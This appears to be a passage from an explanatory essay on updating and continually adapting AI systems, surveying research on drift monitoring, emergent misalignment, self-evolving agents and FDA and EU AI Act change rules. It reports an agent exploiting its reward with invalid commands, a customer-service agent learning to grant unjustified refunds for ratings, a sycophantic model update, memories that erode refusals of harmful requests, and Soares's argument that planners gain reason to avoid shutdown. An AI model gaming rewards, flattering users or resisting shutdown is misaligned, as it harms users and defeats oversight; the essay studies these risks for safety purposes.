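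An alternative to a fixed schedule is to update only when monitoring detects a change. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested this on records from seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts deaths within two weeks. The monitor looks for shifts in the model's outputs, so it doesn't need to wait for outcomes. Updates triggered by the monitor worked better than updates at fixed intervals and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, better than no updates. The paper gives a gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model on a ranking scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. The size of this benefit is doubtful, because it would mean the unchanged model scored at most 0.56.

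In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), updating malware detectors only after a detected change worked about as well as updating them on a schedule, and both did much better than never updating. Detecting changes can therefore reduce how often detectors need retraining, but it doesn't always make them more accurate than scheduled updates do.

### How much new data is enough?

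Once a monitor detects a sudden change, the developer has to decide how long to collect data before retraining. A model retrained too early learns the noise in a small sample, while waiting too long leaves the outdated model in use. *When to Retrain after Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) addresses this trade-off with CALIPER, a method that tests, without training the main model, whether the new data contain a usable pattern. It predicts each new reading from earlier readings since the change, giving more and more weight to the most similar ones. If the error falls steadily as this weight increases, and there are enough similar readings to rely on, CALIPER triggers retraining. On four datasets, this did at least as well as retraining after the best fixed amount of data.

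Older data can help or hurt when a model is updated. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* warns that retraining only on recent data risks catastrophic forgetting, while a model retrained on everything may miss an important shift. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports that earlier comparisons found no single best updating method and that the choice depends on factors such as the amount of new data and how often the predicted event occurs.

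Each update also risks replacing a good model with one that only looks better. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied the common rule of accepting any update that improves the score on validation data, which are held back from training. Across five collections of prediction tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on new data. The share was highest, at 38% to 64%, among updates that raised the validation score by half a point or less.

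An update can appear to improve a system when it doesn't, because developers often try many candidates and pick the one with the highest score, which is partly due to luck. Sunaryono's procedure chooses a candidate on one part of the data and tests it on another. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set minimum, which reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. This requirement makes small, frequent updates harder to justify, since each one must show a gain large enough to distinguish from luck.

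### When a new model does the work

The Perth hospital didn't need a model that adapts in use because it could replace the whole model every month. A full retraining takes about five minutes on four processors. Monthly replacement works because the model is small, the results of each visit arrive quickly, and the hospital owns the data. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* would class this as "dynamic updating", which means regular replacement with ongoing monitoring, rather than as a continuous loop in which monitoring leads directly to further changes.

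According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), both involve regular updates and constant monitoring, whereas conventional updates are infrequent, with only occasional checks.

A large language model is much slower to replace, because training and testing take months. Suppose a developer releases a new model every *r* months, and each model's training data are *g* months old at release. The model's knowledge ages from *g* months at release to *g* + *r* months when its successor takes over, an average of *g* + *r*/2. GPT-5's data were about 11 months old at release. With that delay, releases every six months give an average age of 14 months, and monthly releases still give 11.5. To keep a model's facts current, a developer would have to shorten the delay as well as release more often.

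New models help more with general ability. In the invented example, if a better fixed system scored 60% instead of 45%, changes would have to be 40 tasks apart rather than 16 for adaptation to be worthwhile. If better models arrive often, an organisation may gain more from switching to each one than from slowly adapting the old one. But a new model can also be better at adapting, as GPT-6 Astra was in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Such a model has a smaller *d* and a higher *A* in the formula, so switching to it makes adaptation worthwhile even when changes come faster.

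Replacing a model with a newly trained one can substitute for adaptation when a change is slow compared with the release cycle, affects many users, and appears often in the text that developers collect, as when a widely used programming language gains features over several years. A change in tax rates is also public, but it takes effect on a particular day, so the system has to look up the new rates until a model trained on them is released. A new model would not learn the shipping company's private scripting language unless the company gave the developer its manuals or code.

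## Does a system that adapts keep the behaviour it was tested for?

A company can test a replacement model before anyone relies on it, but a system that adapts in use keeps changing after its tests. Testers check the system's competence, such as whether its code works, and its conduct, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests and stays within its permissions. Adaptation may improve competence while conduct gets worse, because feedback in use mostly shows whether a task got done.

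Suppose the shipping company's assistant misreads an error message and its next command fails. That failure gives it a reason to change. If it instead opens a customer's private file that it doesn't need, the job may go faster, and nothing in the result gives it a reason to stop. After a thousand jobs, the assistant may have learned a lot about moving parcels without learning to leave private files alone.

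### Why skills might spread further than aims

This concern is a special case of an argument Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made in 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*. He claims that an AI's skills will carry over to unfamiliar situations better than the aims and limits its developers trained into it.

Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, since the same logic underlies all of them. Nothing comparable pulls a system towards its developers' aims, because a good planner can plan for almost any goal. Some trained limits, such as accepting shutdown, also get in the way of goals. A system can't finish a task after it is shut down, so a better planner has more reason to avoid shutdown.

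His main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction and gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which helped them reproduce. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they kept these desires but invented contraception.

Soares was writing about a sudden leap to AI that could master whole sciences, which is far beyond an office agent that keeps notes. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, connects the argument to learning after release. He attributes human progress to generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them without limit. A system that learned this way would keep discovering options that its training and testing had never covered. Experiments would correct its false beliefs, but there is no similar check on its aims. Byrnes thought in early 2025 that released models hardly learned this way at all. Agents that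 keep lessons and hide the ones that later fail, as KEEL does, now do so to a modest extent.

### Replies from Pope and Millidge

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that evolution is a poor guide to AI. Animals learn quickly during their lives, but most of what they learn dies with them. Human culture let some of it accumulate across generations. By Pope's rough count, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, so even if only one part in 10,000 reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers already keep most of what is learned, because they put most of their computing into training one large model. Pope therefore concludes that AI training is not due for a comparable jump to a much stronger learner.

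I think this reply is weaker for learning after release. A model with fixed weights resembles an animal without culture, because the lessons from its millions of sessions disappear when each session ends. A shared memory would keep some of those lessons, which is roughly the change Pope credits for the human leap. The effect should be much smaller for AI, though, because a released model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

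Pope considers AI systems that keep refining their own training data a riskier case, because a model gets its values mostly from its data and a feedback loop could carry it away from human values. He still expects the risk to be manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations.

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Beren Millidge (2024) reverses Soares's claim, arguing that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. In AI training, the component that scores answers is often small compared with the model that writes them. He also argues that language models learn about human values from ordinary text, and that a system unsure whether something is acceptable can assume it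 isn't.

After release, this would mean an assistant that recognises one kind of unjustified refund should recognise the next kind too, however good it has become at issuing refunds. Byrnes objects that a system may understand what people want and still not act on it, particularly after it has learned to handle new situations. Millidge also accepts that a system optimising directly for a score can exploit weaknesses in how it is scored. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o suggested that user ratings can be exploited this way.

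If Pope is right, updating a working system by training it in one area should mostly affect its behaviour in that area. If Millidge is right, an updated system that can still judge an action correctly should not easily learn to do the wrong thing.

### Training in one area can change behaviour elsewhere

By 2024 researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which such fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in one common type of model.

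In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then expressed hostile aims in answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. This contradicts Pope's expectation that training mostly affects similar situations, though the rate of such answers depended on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that the team picked after seeing the results, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

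Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general the effect is. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, copies of the same models on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal, and another model scored the completions.

Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became worse than their comparison copies in both runs of the experiment. Three others got worse in one run only. The misconduct appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, stopping early enough to avoid it would have kept at least 90% of the coding skill that the training was meant to teach.

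This is reassuring for a developer who fine-tunes a model once and watches it closely, but less so for continual fine-tuning. The largest models were the most susceptible, and models that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment. The comparison also subtracts any harm caused by fine-tuning on secure code, but a developer who updates a live model has to deal with the total harm. Stopping early works for one training run with a fixed goal, but repeated updates have no natural end.

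Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, were less successful at avoiding the effect. They tried different training schedules and found no strong run that matched the training loss on the narrow task and stayed better aligned. The two results may be compatible, because a model can reach nearly its best score on a task while its training loss is still falling. They also found that the misconduct varied across questions, and that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. If this holds for other kinds of training, a developer might be able to work out, before an update, where to test.

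A live system is unlikely to train on insecure code on purpose, but it may learn to cheat. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 finding that training models to exploit flaws in their reward can also produce broad misconduct, even when the training material contains nothing harmful. The effect was weak or absent in two smaller models. Cursor's Composer learned to exploit its reward by issuing invalid commands on difficult tasks. Cursor reported no wider change in Composer's behaviour, but its account concerns coding, and broad misconduct would show up in other kinds of tasks.

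Before releasing a model, developers may be able to influence how later training changes it. Anthropic tested this in 2026 by adding a stage between the main training on text and the final fine-tuning. In this stage, it trained two models on documents about the values behind their cheese preferences. One model's documents cited affordability and the other's cited support for America. Both models then went through identical fine-tuning that covered only cheese preferences. Afterwards, each model favoured the broader value in its own documents.

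OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a similar stage of training. Training a model on documents about aligned behaviour changed its answers to questions close to those documents. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, there was no substantial difference between training on documents about aligned behaviour and training on documents about misaligned behaviour. This counts against a strong version of Millidge's claim, because the values did not carry over to these settings even without further learning. Both experiments took place before release, so neither shows whether such preparation would last through months of updates.

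### Bad examples in the context

Broad misconduct can also appear without a change to the weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave models eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports and then asked 64 other questions, most of them unrelated. They presented the same advice in one condition as examples of how the model answers and in the other as documents to consult. They repeated the test with ten sets of advice for each topic.

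When the advice appeared as examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of misaligned answers was 30.0 points higher for the financial advice and 31.6 points higher for the sports advice. When the advice appeared as documents, the rate stayed below 1%. In one case, a person who felt isolated after moving abroad asked for help. After the examples, the model recommended cutting off existing friends, but after the documents it suggested learning the language gradually and meeting people.

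The effect was smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. A control message that marked the material as untrusted evidence reduced the rate from 40–56% to zero out of 105 answers in each test. Liu and colleagues did not try attacks designed to get around that message.

For a system that adapts through context, both the content of stored experience and the way the harness presents it matter. Many memory systems show a model its own past actions as examples to learn from. This is often what makes the memory useful, but it is also the more dangerous way to present past actions if some of them were bad.

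### Agents that teach themselves

The most direct evidence comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which measured the safety of agents before and after they improved themselves. The paper studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). No attacker took part in the self-improvement itself.

In one memory experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarising the strategies that worked. The researchers then sent it harmful coding requests. In another experiment, a system searched for the best workflow for ordinary programming problems. In a third, researchers gave seven leading models a record of earlier customer service, sales, medical and financial cases in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. The table shows the results, including those after researchers tried the simple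 fix of adding an instruction to think independently or attend to safety.

| What changed | What the test measured | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of bug-fixing strategies | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow for programming | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of rewarded shortcuts | Cases handled against the interests of the user or the business | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

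The coding agent's refusal rate had dropped by 45 percentage points, and the fix restored 12.5 of them, or 28%. Its rate of successful responses to harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, then fell to 13.1% with the fix. The workflow agent had refused only about a third of the requests to begin with, so its drop is less alarming than the ratio makes it look. One step in its new workflow chose among several drafts and tended to pick the most detailed, even when that was the most harmful.

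The third row bears on Millidge's argument. Without a memory, none of the seven models handled any of these cases badly, so they could evidently tell the right action. With the memory, they often chose what had earned good feedback. In one medical case, a model told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote the histories in the memory by hand, though, so the 71.8% shows how strongly a misleading record can influence a model but is little evidence of how often such a record would arise in use.

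In a longer simulation, an agent built up its own record over 100 rounds of customer service, and the team tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its conduct was stable through round 50, so a company that tested it then would have found nothing wrong, but at round 60 it was suddenly much worse. Between those two tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. With only ten test requests and one reported run, this is closer to a case study than a measurement.

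Changes to the weights caused a more gradual decline. Shao and colleagues tested the safety of small models every ten steps over 200 steps of training on coding problems the models invented and solved themselves. The models' safety fell steadily, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Some of the models had not received the usual training as an assistant, so they were less restrained to begin with. But a 70-billion-weight Llama model that had received such training also became less safe after training on planning tasks it had helped to create. Extra safety training for one of the small models raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

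A computer-use agent also stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding suspicious websites after training on tasks chosen to correct its recent failures. This resembles the forgetting of skills, except that tests of the agent's ordinary work would not reveal the loss.

The results for tools are harder to interpret. Agents built on eight leading models wrote a tool for one harmless task and then reused it on a more sensitive one, and 65.5% of the second tasks involved a security flaw. The main results include no comparison with the same agents writing new code for each task, so it is unclear how much of the risk came from reuse. When the agents imported public software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, they rejected it at most 7.28% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised this to about 69% for two of the models.

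The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes tests of memory and tool drift in its assessment of AI risks. It compares each model's behaviour with and without accumulated memory in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The condition without memory serves as a stateless baseline for conduct, and this comparison could become a routine test for any agent that keeps notes.

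### Seeing and undoing a change

Bad conduct, like factual mistakes, is easier to remove from a memory file than from the weights, but the operator must first notice it. Noticing it is also easier in a memory file, because anyone can read the file, while an update to the weights gives a reviewer only billions of changed numbers.

Reading a memory doesn't always reveal the problem. The coding agent's notes came from fixing bugs, and a reviewer would probably have seen ordinary programming advice. In the refund case, every record could be accurate, and the harm came from the pattern the agent drew from them. A large memory is also too long to read in full. A better check is to run the agent on the same requests with and without the memory and compare its behaviour, as Shao and colleagues did.

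A lesson is harder to remove once it has been copied. If an agent shares it with a thousand other instances, clearing one memory leaves the rest unchanged. If developers later train a new model on those agents' work, the lesson may move into the weights, where it can't be deleted as easily as a file. An operator therefore needs a record of where each lesson came from and where it went. KEEL provides part of this record by storing the evidence with each claim.

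### Testing a system that will change

A test before release applies to a particular combination of weights, context, tools and harness. If the system later acquires a memory, the test results describe an earlier version of it. Even when a system stays fixed, its behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in use. OpenAI acknowledges that models which appear aligned in training and internal tests may not be robustly aligned in real use.

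Suppose specialists can review 3,000 responses a week. If they find no failures in 3,000 responses from one fixed version, the failure rate on requests of that kind is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, because

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.001.

At Cursor's pace of about 33 versions a week, the specialists can review about 90 responses from each version. If they find no failures in those 90, they can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3.3%. Automated tests can run on every version, but they cover only the failures that someone has thought to write a test for.

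Comparing each version with the last one can also miss a slow decline. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each update lowers this by 0.3 percentage points. With 3,000 automated test requests per version, a drop of that size is hard to distinguish from noise, so every update passes. After 33 updates the refusal rate is about 89%. The company would notice the decline if it compared each version with the original release.

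Neither approach would have caught the refund agent in time, because its conduct changed abruptly between tests. Developers could instead test how a system adapts. Before release, they would run it through months of simulated work, including misleading feedback and tempting shortcuts, and test its conduct at intervals. This would reveal which experiences cause trouble, but only in situations the designers imagined. For this reason, Byrnes doubts that testing before release can give high confidence in a system that learns without limit. He compares the problem to predicting how a person's values will change over decades.

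Supervision during use is the other safeguard, and Byrnes thinks it makes a real difference. An operator can check a random sample of actions, withhold some permissions whatever the system learns, and return it to a tested state at regular intervals. Each of these measures limits adaptation somewhat. For example, an agent that loses its memory every month has to relearn the company's scripting language each time, unless someone reviews and keeps that part of its memory.

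### What regulators ask for

Medical regulators faced this question before agents with memories were common. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change before it sells the changed device. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

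The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has to describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use, and the FDA recommends listing only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. Plans can cover automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals.

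The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Article 15 also requires providers to reduce the risk that a learning system's biased outputs feed back into its later inputs, and Article 72 requires them to monitor the system throughout its life.

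These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Both sets of rules suit a system with a narrow task and a clear measure of success. A plan for an admissions model like the one at the Perth hospital could specify monthly retraining on the hospital's own records, a maximum error in predicted beds, and a return to the old version if the new one exceeds that error. The model only outputs a probability, so retraining can change little else about its behaviour.

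An agent that writes its own lessons is harder to cover in such a plan, because its provider can't list the lessons in advance. The plan could still set limits on the process, such as which tools the agent may add, which permissions never change, and how many tasks it may complete before someone repeats the original conduct tests. It is unclear whether regulators would accept such limits as a description of predetermined changes. The AI Act also doesn't specify whether an agent that only adds to a memory file "continues to learn". Most office agents, including the shipping company's assistant, would probably fall outside both sets of rules, so their operators would have to decide when a changed system needs new tests.
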